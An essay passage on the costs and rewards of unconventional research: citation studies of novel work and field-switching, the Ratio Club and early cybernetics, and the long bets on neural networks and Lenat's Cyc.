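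A pair of journals is a crude sign of a new idea, and the study left out papers that journals had rejected. But the delay matters to anyone who needs a job soon. A researcher on a three-year contract could do work that colleagues will consider important only after the contract ends. The HHMI investigators, who had the funding to wait, also needed more than three years to pull ahead.

Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans asked in 2015 whether unusual problems were worth the risk for scientists. They analysed millions of biomedical papers as a growing map of connections between chemicals. Conservative papers covered connections already on the map, while innovative ones added a new connection or chemical. Innovative papers were rare. They were more likely to have a high impact, but the researchers estimated that the extra citations did not make up for the greater risk of publishing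 nothing.

Suppose a safe project has a 90 percent chance of publication and earns ten citations if published. Its expected return is nine citations. A bold project that would earn fifteen citations if published needs a 60 percent chance of publication to match that. Below 60 percent, a scientist who wants citations should choose the safe project, even though bold projects look better when only published papers are counted.

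Foster and his colleagues also found that winners of major scientific prizes used innovative strategies more often. They suggested that scientists occasionally gamble in the hope of extraordinary success, not because the average return is good. The weak point in their work is the failure rate, the number a newcomer would most like to know. They had to infer it because publication records don't include failed projects.

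AI may have made safe work even more attractive. *Risky Business*, an article from FQxI, which funds foundational physics research, describes a January 2026 study by Evans and others of 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't and advanced faster in their careers, but their use of AI favoured established fields over new ones. Productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so AI probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The papers also predate the AI systems of late 2026, which can do much more of the research themselves. If AI mainly makes it easier to produce work that colleagues already know how to judge, a researcher who spends three years on an odd idea will fall further behind their peers in publications than before.

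### The cost of changing fields

Many newcomers to a young field trained in an older one. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied established researchers who changed subjects and found that the further they moved from their previous work, the less impact the new work had. According to Nature Asia, the main analysis covered 1.7 million American patents and 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. Large moves were associated with fewer citations, fewer hits and more difficulty getting published. The penalty appeared across fields, career stages and funding arrangements.

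Researchers don't choose at random whether to pivot, and some may leave a subject because their work there was going badly. A reviewer for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, raised other concerns in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), including the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, and benefits of pivoting that the study had hardly explored. Timing could matter a lot, since recognition for novel work often comes late and from other fields.

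Covid-19 research is probably the nearest thing in these data to a new field, because so many scientists turned to it at once. Their pandemic papers generally had a high impact, since people badly needed the information, but the estimated impact was much lower for scientists whose earlier work was further from the subject. Covid researchers could draw on virology and epidemiology, so people from nearby subjects arrived with methods that already worked. The penalty for outsiders could be smaller in a pre-paradigmatic field, where it is less clear which earlier training counts as nearby.

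Early-career researchers seem to give up more citations than senior colleagues do when they spread their attention across areas. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares the same biomedical researchers at different times. When a researcher became more specialised by one standard deviation, their papers attracted 25.7 percent more citations on average. The benefit shrank over a career but did not become a disadvantage at any stage studied. Researchers may also specialise because their work in an area is going well, so some of the success could have come first.

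If established scientists lose by changing fields because they leave behind expertise and contacts, people who change before their careers begin should lose less. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American university. In 38.5 percent of them, the applicant applied in a different subject from their last degree. After allowing for grades, test scores and other characteristics, an average-sized move lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 percent. Having undergraduate grades 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale would have had about the same effect.

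The disadvantage of changing subjects was larger after admission. At any given time, students who had made an average-sized move were about 10.7 percent less likely to graduate than students who had stayed in their subject. They published about as much and attracted about as many citations, and Xiang and colleagues found no reliable sign that more of them had exceptional success. All the data came from one university, and some unmeasured trait, such as a taste for novelty, could lead people both to change subjects and to leave their programmes. The study also can't show what their new departments gained from them. Even so, the findings give people who move early little reason to expect that a greater chance of a breakthrough will make up for the extra difficulty.

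A recommendation from someone who published in the new subject appeared to remove about three-quarters of the admission penalty. The estimate was uncertain, and statistically significant on only two of the study's three measures of distance. Still, it suggests that an insider's approval can help by persuading a committee that an applicant is serious about the field. The applicant doesn't have to adopt the insider's favourite problem to get a letter.

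### After a leading scientist dies

Outsiders may also stay out of a field because of who is already in it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tracked subfields of the life sciences after an eminent researcher died prematurely and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. The timing of these deaths doesn't depend on the state of the field, so they come closer to a natural experiment than most career changes do.

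After a star scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the subfield, and other people published more. In an earlier version of the paper, based on 452 deaths, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that non-collaborators' output rose by 8.6 percent on average. The non-collaborators' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many of these researchers had not worked in the subfield before.

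After a subfield lost its leader, outsiders entered only if the remaining researchers seemed less hostile to foreign ideas. Azoulay and colleagues thought that intellectual, social and resource barriers kept people out, and that star scientists tended to hold on to their positions "a bit too long". Phillips and Zuckerman's work on status suggests that eminent people are freer to deviate. Both can be true, because a leader who was once free to start something unusual may later make it harder for others to do the same.

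The newcomers were mostly working scientists with laboratories and reputations elsewhere, so the result is not direct evidence about beginners. They also entered subfields with accepted methods, where others could recognise their contributions fairly soon. In a pre-paradigmatic field, a leader's departure might make room for better ideas, or it might remove the only person connecting several unrelated projects.

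It is also unclear what had stopped the outsiders. Some may have had ideas for years but expected the star to reject them, while others may have assumed the star already had the subject covered and never thought about it. Their publication records would look the same. The first group needed a fair hearing, which a different journal or funder could perhaps have given them, while the second needed somebody to tell them that the subject still had room for new ideas.

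## Early cybernetics: clubs, patrons and work done outside the job

Cybernetics was the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener put it in the 1948 book that made the word famous. Its early researchers wanted to explain how brains adapt to their surroundings, often by building machines that adapted too. They borrowed from engineering, mathematics, physiology and psychiatry. The subject belonged to no single university department, so people interested in it had to find one another, and about twenty of them met in the basement of a London hospital.

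### A dining club without professors

In July 1949 John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases, wrote to a colleague proposing a dining club for people who wanted to discuss cybernetics freely. *The Ratio Club*, by Husbands and Holland, reconstructs the club's history from letters, notebooks and interviews with surviving members. The club met regularly from 1949 to 1955 and eventually had 21 members, including Alan Turing.

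Bates wanted only people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". Many British biologists could plausibly meet this condition because they had spent the war working on radar or gunnery, where they learned about feedback and picking out signals from noise. The rule favoured people who had reached the ideas without encouragement from a famous book. Bates had to judge who qualified, and he softened the wording for John Westcott, a doctoral student who had just spent a year in Wiener's laboratory.

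The other official rule was that no professor could join, and any member who became one was supposed to resign. Bates thought senior people would inhibit the rest. In practice the rule was more about rank than age. Three members were doctoral students, but the psychiatrist Ross Ashby was 46 and directed research at a hospital. He joked in his journal that his "chronically juvenile appearance" must have got him in. Professors could still come as guests, and the American neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch gave the opening talk. It disappointed nearly everyone, and Bates complained that McCulloch recited stored passages like a parrot.

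Bates had planned to serve a meal and then let someone open a discussion, but the usual evening was drinks, a talk, a buffet with beer, and more talk. Over the first few months, each member described their work for up to 25 minutes, in an order Bates took from a table of random numbers. He asked members not to impose a direction on the club or use their "personal weight", but he steered it himself by persuading particular people to speak when he thought the topics had become unbalanced.

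### What members took from the meetings

Horace Barlow, a doctoral student in physiology at Cambridge, probably gained the most. Bates sent him an invitation along with Claude Shannon's papers on information theory, which were hard to get in Britain. Shannon had found a way to measure the information in a message, and Barlow saw that physiologists might use it to study nerves. Philip Woodward, a mathematician who worked on radar, explained the theory to the club's biologists. Barlow later argued that the nervous system recodes what the senses detect to remove repetition, and he became a leading neuroscientist of vision. In 2001 he described much of his later work as "flowing from those evening meetings".

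Thomas Gold, later a famous astrophysicist, was then working on a theory that the ear relies on feedback. He remembered the club as the only group that understood the theory at the time. Gold had many allies there, and even one made a large difference to participants in Asch's experiments. Woodward and Westcott felt they had given the others more than they received, but they still disliked missing a meeting.

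Influence is harder to establish for other members. Husbands and Holland think the club's biologists helped to turn Donald MacKay from a physicist into a brain scientist, but MacKay said that a year among American neurophysiologists in 1951 had completed the change. Memories had also faded by the time of the interviews, some fifty years later. The surviving members were evenly split on whether they had pronounced "Ratio" as in the ratio of two numbers or as "rat-ee-oh".

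The members might have done well without the club. Several had already had more responsibility during the war than most scientists get in a lifetime. John Pringle had run all of Britain's airborne radar development when he was barely thirty. Westcott started the war as an engineering apprentice who mostly fetched and filed orders. He badgered his way into a radar laboratory, where he and two other men in their early twenties were completely free to design a new artillery radar set. People with this experience probably needed less permission in 1949 than an ordinary doctoral student.

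A case history can show how an arrangement worked and sometimes, as with Barlow, trace an idea from one person to another, but it can't show how often such clubs help. Husbands and Holland say the club is extraordinary partly because so many of its members became prominent, which means they chose it knowing the outcome. There may have been other dining clubs with the same rules in 1949, but historians rarely write about clubs that produced nothing.

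### One man's friends

Bates told the first meeting that the membership was somewhat arbitrary, because he had drawn it from a network around his friends. All the members were men. The mathematician Jack Good came as Bates's guest in December 1950, when his wartime colleague Turing was speaking. He wrote afterwards to ask whether he could join, which an equally able person who had never met Bates could hardly have done. Bates replied that new members joined by invitation but that he would like to have him. Good was the last member to join.

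The club therefore gave its members external validation and freed them from needing the usual kind. A doctoral student who was invited learned that people he admired saw him as a colleague. The invitation brought no money or title, and members received it before they had to impress anybody at a meeting. But Bates also looked for people who were "good value" in an argument, which presumably counted against anyone who thought slowly or disliked being interrupted.

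Ashby wanted to turn the club into a formal scientific society with open membership. He also proposed admitting J.Z. Young, a professor of anatomy who had come to several meetings as a guest. Young headed the department where another member, Donald Sholl, worked. Sholl protested to Bates that the discussions were valuable because "questions of academic status do not arise". Sociologists who study status would expect someone with a career still to make to be especially careful in front of his head of department. For Sholl to speak freely, the club had to exclude at least one person who had plenty to contribute.

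Attendance was already a problem by late 1951, when half or more of the members had missed each of the last three meetings. Grey Walter, a brain researcher, struggled to pay for the journey from Bristol, and Woodward had to use part of his annual leave. Bates arranged fewer, longer meetings, some outside London, which helped for a while. By 1955 members had families and busier careers, and cybernetics had become respectable. Nine members came to a reunion in 1958 and suggested younger people who might join, but nothing came of it.

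Husbands and Holland conclude that the club stopped because it had served its purpose. Its rules would have made it hard to continue anyway, because it admitted nobody new and asked successful members to resign, and many members became professors. Williams (2024), in *A serendipity of mavericks*, argues that the club was the most visible part of British cybernetics but not the most significant.

### Research as a hobby

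When the club first met, Ashby had been working on his theory of the brain in private for 21 years. He kept a journal from 1928, when he was a medical student, until 1972, filling 25 volumes. According to Jill Ashby's *Biography* of her father, the journal was unrelated to his daily work. He described it as a retreat where he could think "untroubled by social, financial and other distractions".

Mental hospitals paid Ashby to treat patients, run laboratory tests and study enzymes, so his work on the theory didn't depend on what other people thought of it. In 1938 the superintendent of his hospital mentioned the work approvingly in an annual report, but he died soon afterwards, and his successor never mentioned Ashby in his own reports. A researcher employed to develop the theory might have lost the job at that point, but Ashby was employed as a pathologist, so he carried on.

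Ashby's job left him free to choose what to work on, but it gave him no way of knowing whether the work was any good, and he still wanted approval. In June 1944 he noted a plan to attract attention by publicly contradicting some dogmatic statement, preferably one by an eminent authority. In July a professor of physics stayed overnight and left convinced by one of Ashby's papers, and Ashby recorded the visit in red ink.

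In 1946 Ashby designed the homeostat, a machine to demonstrate how a brain might adapt. It had four connected units, each with a magnet that moved in response to the other three. If a magnet swung too far, the machine changed its own settings more or less at random, and kept doing so until all four magnets settled. Turing advised him to simulate this on the ACE, a computer Turing was then designing. Instead, he and a laboratory assistant built the machine in their spare time, using surplus bomb-control units from the Royal Air Force.

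The homeostat worked in March 1948, more than two years before even a pilot version of the ACE was finished. Turing's suggestion was good, since scientists now routinely simulate such systems, but Ashby would have waited a long time if he had deferred to the better-known Turing.

Walter's best-known cybernetic work was closer to his job. He studied the brain's electrical activity at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, and alongside that research he built his "tortoises", small wheeled robots that could find their way to a light and recharge themselves. Each had only two artificial nerve cells. Pickering (2010), in *The Cybernetic Brain*, notes that Walter and Ashby both spent their careers in brain research, often in psychiatric settings. Their jobs therefore kept them close to the problem, even when their employers were paying for something else. Pickering's cyberneticians aren't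 a representative sample, since he says he chose the ones who interested him.

Working this way was slow. Ashby did not publish on his theory until 1940, and his first book appeared in 1952, 24 years after he started the journal. He also had few people to pass the work on to. The assistant who helped build the homeostat left for National Service after about a year. Walter's approach, in which researchers build whole robots to test ideas about brains, became prominent in AI only decades later. More students might have shortened that delay, though the state of electronics could also explain it.

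Ashby got students when he moved to the University of Illinois in 1961, aged 57. His daughter reports that he found his nine years there exhausting but the most productive and enjoyable of his life. He wrote most in his journal during the Ratio Club years. His independence had protected the theory for two decades, but he seems to have done best when he also had company.

In 1959 he became director of the Burden institute, where his methods were unpopular and his relations with Walter suffered. Carrigan (2019), in *Cybernetics as a way of life*, quotes Pickering on the "continuing marginality of cybernetics to established institutions" and wonders whether early British sociology lost its liveliness by becoming an established discipline. Cybernetics mostly avoided this, but it also had less to hold it together. Pickering says in Cosmonaut's interview *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain* (2021)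 that regular meetings had more or less joined its strands, and that these later drifted back into separate disciplines.

### The Macy conferences

The best-known of those meetings were the American Macy conferences, named after the foundation that sponsored them. McCulloch chaired them from 1946 to 1953, and they brought mathematicians and engineers together with brain scientists and, increasingly, social scientists. An editor prepared transcripts for publication, so people who had never attended could read the arguments. The Ratio Club, by contrast, kept no detailed record of its discussions. Holland and Husbands (2011) explain in *The origins of British cybernetics* that the club influenced science only through its members.

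McCulloch invited several of those members as guests, including Ashby in 1952. *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012) reports that the engineer Julian Bigelow interrupted almost every sentence of Ashby's second talk, until the editor of the transcripts asked McCulloch to make him wait. Bigelow and another engineer, Jerome Wiesner, then made 12 of the 14 comments in the discussion. Bates had excluded senior people to keep conversation free, but here a junior guest was best protected by a chairman with enough authority to stop interruptions.

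Ashby thought that random changes could help a machine to outdo its designer. Wiesner rightly replied that someone looking for a card in a shuffled pack gains nothing by searching at random, and may waste time looking at the same cards again. With 52 cards, a search without repeats takes 26.5 looks on average, while picking a card at random each time takes 52. Ashby resisted this argument at the conference but later wrote in his journal that his emphasis on randomness "was misplaced". By then his paper was in press, and William Hick, a fellow member of the Ratio Club, made the same objection in print.

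On that trip Ashby also met Heinz von Foerster, who edited the transcripts. Eight years later von Foerster offered him the professorship at Illinois, which gave him a salary and students in addition to the good conversation he had found at the club.

McCulloch could give the people he supported a good deal of independence. He invited MacKay to spend 1951 in his laboratory, partly to test a theory that McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published about how the brain recognises shapes and musical chords. MacKay's results contradicted their proposed mechanism. McCulloch reported this himself at the last Macy conference and was pleased that their ideas had become precise enough to test. Newcomers can't count on finding a patron like that, but they might learn how much independence a prospective patron allows by asking what happened to the last person who proved that patron wrong.

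### Walter Pitts and his patrons

Pitts relied on patrons far more than Ashby or MacKay did. He was eighteen, homeless and without qualifications when a medical student, Jerome Lettvin, introduced him to McCulloch in Chicago. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts published a paper that treated nerve cells as simple switches and showed how networks of them could perform logic. Their model is an ancestor of today's neural networks. Pitts soon joined Wiener at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in 1951 Wiener persuaded MIT to hire a group that brought Pitts, McCulloch and Lettvin together. Wikipedia's *Walter Pitts* says that Pitts turned down every advanced degree and position of authority that MIT offered him, partly because he would have had to sign his name.

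In 1952 Wiener suddenly broke with McCulloch and his group. Several accounts blame Wiener's wife, Margaret, who disliked McCulloch. The break is well documented, but this explanation is an inference about a private marriage. Pitts drank heavily in later life and died in 1969 at 46. The Science Bookstore (2014) links Pitts's decline to the quarrel, saying he stayed friends with McCulloch but lost touch with almost everyone else.

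That may exaggerate Pitts's isolation. In *Reminiscences of McCulloch and Pitts and some others* (2004), the British researcher Alex Andrew recalls a "fruitful and colourful period" with the group in the mid-1950s, after the split, when Pitts was still a member. The Ashbys found Pitts staying at McCulloch's house in 1955. He may still have been unhappy, and drink or illness could have harmed him regardless of what Wiener did. Easterling noted in *Walter Pitts* (2001) that nobody had written a biography of him and that the details of his life were sketchy.

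Even Lettvin's memory of the group was unreliable on at least one point. In *Warren and Walter* he wrote that neither McCulloch nor Pitts knew of Turing's paper on computing machines when they worked on theirs. But their 1943 paper, for which Lettvin helped draw the figures, discusses Turing's definition of computability, and McCulloch said in 1948 that he had started from the wrong angle before he read Turing. Lettvin's mistake is a reason for caution about anyone's account of why Wiener left.

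Pitts's story is a warning about relying on only one or two people for permission. When Ashby's supportive superintendent died, Ashby still had a medical qualification that any hospital would recognise. Pitts had refused a degree, the nearest equivalent, so his standing depended much more on people who knew him. But a degree would not have replaced Wiener's friendship, and Pitts kept his place in McCulloch's group after the break with Wiener.

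## Neural networks and Cyc: two long-held bets in AI

The networks that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943 could perform logic, but somebody had to work out every connection in advance. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, built the perceptron, a network that learned its connections from examples. The idea fell out of favour within about ten years and took another forty to prevail, so people often cite it as proof that persistence works. Douglas Lenat persisted for nearly as long with Cyc, a project to give computers common sense, but it never did what he had predicted.

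### The perceptron and the book against it

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. When it gets an example wrong, it adjusts the weights a little. Rosenblatt claimed that if any set of weights could sort the examples correctly, this procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reports that Marvin Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, didn't believe this at first. The claim turned out to be correct, and Minsky began to wonder what a perceptron could not do.

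One simple task is to output yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is t. The machine must output no when both inputs are off, so t is at least 0. It must output yes when either input is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t. Their sum is therefore greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the machine also outputs yes when both inputs are on. Training cannot fix this. An extra layer can, if one unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third outputs yes only when the first fires without the second. But Rosenblatt had no reliable way to train the units in the middle.

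Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert proved much more general limits of this kind in *Perceptrons* (1969). Their proofs covered machines with one layer of trainable weights. They offered only a pessimistic intuitive judgment about machines with more layers. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that no enthusiast considered the single-layer machine typical, and that the abilities of the others were "still mostly unexplored". Most AI researchers nevertheless concluded from the book that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing.

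Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved to find out why. Some of the damage came before the book. Two of the other leading groups had given up neural networks by 1969, and an official at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main funder, recalled that he had failed to attract more money well before then. Publicity had also made him enemies. After a Navy press release in 1958, the *New York Times* predicted that the perceptron would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

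Minsky and Papert were also competing with Rosenblatt for money. They favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and Papert later admitted that "some hostility" lay behind their research. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the sweeping interpretation of their book resulted from symbolic AI's rise, because it helped justify the new field's institutions and funding. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert mocked the standard history as a fairy tale about two daughters of cybernetics, one natural and one artificial, and pointed out that over half of the book was about what perceptrons could do.

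Olazaran goes further, arguing that technical superiority can't explain how a scientific dispute ends, because the dispute itself decides which side counts as superior. His own evidence suggests otherwise. Nobody in the 1960s could train networks with several layers, and Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Navy, thought that a larger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. The sceptics had good reasons not to fund bigger perceptrons, but much weaker reasons for thinking that no neural network would ever work.

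Minsky thought the book had also discouraged beginners by being "too good". He and Papert had proved all the easy results, so students had nothing to start on. Rosenblatt kept working on Tobermory, a machine meant to see, hear and speak, until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

### ARPA's favourites

The largest grants for AI came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Defense Department set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. ARPA could offer a researcher hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, compared with $40,000 or $50,000 from the Navy. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) credits ARPA and other defence offices with most of the federal support for AI. From 1962, J.C.R. Licklider, the first director of ARPA's computing office, used its money to promote time-sharing, in which many people use one computer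 at once, and what he called "a network of thinking centers" (Kita, *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, 2003).

His office often chose people before it chose projects. The Good Science Project quotes two historians who describe programme managers phoning researchers to ask if they would like to do something for ARPA. Such a call was a very clear form of permission. A researcher who got one had money, computers and the trust of someone important, and didn't have to persuade a committee that an unusual idea would work.

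Researchers the managers didn't know were much less likely to get a call. Licklider had come from MIT, sent it a lot of money, and later went back to run the ARPA-funded project that included Minsky's group. *The Man Who Buried His Teacher*, a polemical essay about this period, quotes the historian Thomas Haigh calling the arrangement "a little too cozy by modern standards". Bates had also filled the Ratio Club from a network around his friends, but people he left out could still get grants elsewhere. For a long time AI researchers in America had no comparable alternative to ARPA, and the centres it supported also controlled most of the computers.

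Rosenblatt was outside this circle. He had been active in the peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance, but the Navy funded him anyway. ARPA preferred symbolic AI. The Navy official who remembered Rosenblatt's money troubles thought that blaming ARPA for delaying neural networks by decades was "too easy an answer", since more money doesn't always produce more progress.

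The researchers ARPA favoured eventually lost some of their freedom too. By the 1970s the agency wanted military relevance and dated milestones. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* recounts how Stanford researchers had to restructure a promising proposal to add them, and quotes the computer scientist Les Earnest's objection that "there's no way to schedule discoveries". ARPA's support couldn't make an idea work, either. The writer Gwern argues that expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) and autonomous robots, both part of ARPA's large computing programme in the 1980s, would have failed whoever was in charge, because they were too hard or needed computing power that didn't exist. Funders may have less influence over whether an idea works than over who is still working on it when the technology is ready.

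### The people who carried on

In the 1970s a small number of researchers kept working on neural networks, and a larger share of them were in Europe than before. Many moved towards neuroscience and psychology, where a network could be interesting as a model of the brain even if it was no use to engineers. Ashby had kept going in a similar way, working on his theory while hospitals paid him for other work.

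Geoffrey Hinton began a PhD on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1972. His adviser told him every week that he was wasting his time, according to *Mr. Robot* (Onstad, 2018). Hinton's main argument was that the brain has to work somehow, and nobody programs it. That was a good reason to think that some network could learn, but not to think that he would find one.

Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists posts without a break from January 1976, including ones at a cognitive science programme in San Diego and a psychology research unit in Cambridge. Carnegie Mellon University made him an assistant professor of computer science in 1982, when he had published only two refereed journal papers. He has said that he never took a computer science course. Someone in the department must have judged him by something other than his publication record.

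In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper on back-propagation, a way to train the middle layers that Rosenblatt had been unable to train. After the network produces an answer, the method works backwards from the error, calculates how much a small change to each weight would reduce it, and adjusts all the weights. Other people had already discovered versions of this, but the paper showed that the middle units could learn useful features by themselves, and any sceptic with a computer could try the method.

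Neural networks had a boom in the late 1980s, which people often leave out when they tell the story of Hinton's thirty lonely years. But his Toronto colleague Graeme Hirst, quoted in Toronto Global's *The Toronto Region AI Origin Story*, remembers that in 1987 most AI researchers still thought neural networks "were going nowhere". Perhaps the revival reached psychologists and physicists before it reached computer scientists.

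That year Hinton moved to Canada. He disliked American policy in Central America and didn't want to depend on Defense Department money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit funded mostly by public money, offered him a fellowship that let him do research alongside teaching at the University of Toronto. He told CIFAR that the offer was part of the reason he came.

Yann LeCun spent a short time with Hinton in Toronto and then went into industry. Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun* says he joined AT&T's Bell Labs in 1988, and the Simons Foundation's *Yann LeCun* adds that he worked briefly at the electronics company NEC before becoming a professor at New York University in 2003. At Bell Labs he developed networks that read handwriting, which banks used to process cheques. An encyclopedia entry, *Yann LeCun*, says the system read over 10 percent of American cheques around 2000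 but gives no source for the figure. Even if the true share was smaller, banks are unlikely to have kept using a system that misread the amounts.

After a PhD on speech recognition, Yoshua Bengio worked on handwriting with LeCun at Bell Labs, then became a professor in Montreal. In Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*, LeCun credits him with pioneering the use of neural networks to model language. When two researchers influenced by Bengio published a language system in 2008, specialists in the field were sceptical at first. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all had salaries, and at least some of their work was useful, but their colleagues still doubted that neural networks would go much further.

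### A small programme in Canada

By 2004 neural networks were unfashionable again. Hinton, Bengio and others asked CIFAR for a programme that would bring together computer scientists, biologists and engineers who wanted to know how brains learn. Mel Silverman, the official who had to recommend it, was a physician. He liked the group's ambition and noticed that the others went quiet when Hinton spoke. CIFAR agreed to spend about $10 million over ten years.

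If the fifteen or so people at the proposal meeting had shared this equally, each would have received about $67,000 a year, too little to run a laboratory. Contact with other researchers may have mattered more to them than the money. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists LeCun and Andrew Ng among the early members. In 2005 the programme started a week-long summer school with 28 students, and over 2,700 people have since attended it or its successors. CIFAR has an obvious interest in emphasizing its own role, and the programme's members would probably have continued their work without it. But the programme gave them colleagues to compare results with, and gave students a reason to believe that the subject had a future.

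Ilya Sutskever, who joined Hinton's laboratory in the early 2000s, told Onstad that its ten or so students felt like outsiders with "a rare insight". Hinton joked that he could choose students with good judgment, meaning that "they agreed with me". A group that was completely wrong could have felt just as special, and its leader could have recruited in the same way. Everyone could also have listened to that leader, as Silverman observed that everyone listened to Hinton.

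In 2009 Hinton's students trained a network to recognise the basic sounds of speech. Hemmadi (2023) reports in *Canada helped lay the foundations for today’s AI boom* that it did better than anything industry had produced in three decades. Hinton offered to send a student to show BlackBerry's maker how to use the method, but the company declined. The student went to Google, which built the method into Android phones.

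The results of a 2012 contest converted most sceptics. Entrants had to label photographs from a collection called ImageNet using 1,000 categories. Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky entered a large neural network trained on graphics processors. Its five best guesses missed the correct label about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. The organisers had chosen the pictures and the scoring method, so nobody could accuse the researchers of setting themselves an easy test.

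Google bought the three men's new company in March 2013. The encyclopedia entry *Geoffrey Hinton* puts the price at $44 million, and The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy* treats the purchase as the start of an exodus of researchers to the United States. LeCun joined Facebook later that year. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing, and Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Sutskever told Onstad that "now we've become the establishment."

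### Forty years of writing down common sense

In 1981 Lenat had a success that was easier to check than anything Hinton had done. He entered a tournament of the game Traveller with a strategy devised by his program Eurisko, and beat several hundred players. WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) opens with the event. According to a Dignity Memorial obituary, the organisers changed the rules the next year to defeat the strategy, and Lenat and Eurisko found another way to win.

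However, Eurisko needed a person to help it decide which ideas were worth pursuing. Lenat thought computers in general lacked the knowledge people take for granted. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), he liked to tell people that a program had once diagnosed his car with measles. In 1984 he set out to write this common sense down by hand.

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, explains that Lenat planned to express knowledge as statements of logic and have a computer combine them to reach conclusions. In an example from MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Cyc contained the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat side by side, so Cyc inferred that they knew each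 other and identified a possible case of insider dealing. Lenat thought that computers failed because nobody had told them millions of such things, which people find too obvious to mention.

He had patient backers. An Austin consortium of American technology companies supported Cyc for its first ten years and gave him several dozen researchers. In 1994 the project became a separate company, Cycorp, which won its first substantial government contract in 1996, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*. Military and intelligence agencies probably supplied about half of the company's income until 2010. Commercial customers supplied the rest, and after 2010 they supplied all of it.

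In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. He expected it would then know enough to learn by reading ordinary text, and eventually to carry out scientific experiments. Cyc had about a million entries by 1994. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu that puts the final total at about 30 million, after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, an average of about fifty people for forty years. Liu found that Lenat had repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough, and concluded that the project failed.

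After Lenat died in 2023, Marcus defended him in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* as the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, and complained that too few people in AI even know what Cyc is. Wolfram agrees with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but that doesn't settle whether people have to enter it by hand. Cyc's best defence may be that customers paid for it for many years. However, a bank that wants to catch insider dealing needs Cyc only for that task, so its payments don't test Lenat's larger claim that entering enough knowledge would let Cyc learn the rest by itself. Outsiders could do little to check that claim, because Cycorp kept most of the collection private and rarely entered public tests.

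### What an observer could have seen at the time

The comparison is slightly unfair to Lenat, because neural networks are a broad approach that many groups pursued and Cyc was a single project. Rosenblatt's Tobermory is in some ways a closer match to Cyc, and it failed too, even though his conviction about neural networks proved right.

Judging ideas by small, checkable successes would have favoured Lenat in 1984. His program Eurisko had won two tournaments, while Hinton had few publications and no practical application. But Cyc relied on a different method, so Eurisko's victories were weak evidence for it. An observer should have counted only successes of the disputed idea itself, and by that standard neither man had much to show until back-propagation in 1986. By the late 1990s neural networks were being used to read cheques, while Cyc still wasn't learning by reading.

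Cyc also had later successes, such as the insider-dealing case, so an observer also needed to ask whether the work was getting easier, as its supporters had promised. Lenat had promised that people could gradually stop entering knowledge by hand, but in 2016 Cycorp was still interviewing specialists and feeding their knowledge into Cyc for each new application. Similar methods of training neural networks worked on handwriting, then speech and then photographs, without anyone writing new rules for each.

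This sign would have misled people in 1969. Minsky and Papert wrote that perceptrons did well on very simple problems and got worse quickly as the tasks became harder. They were right about the machines of the time, but an observer who judged the whole approach by this would have been wrong for reasons nobody could have demonstrated until computers improved. The same sign could still mislead people about any idea that depends on equipment nobody has built yet.

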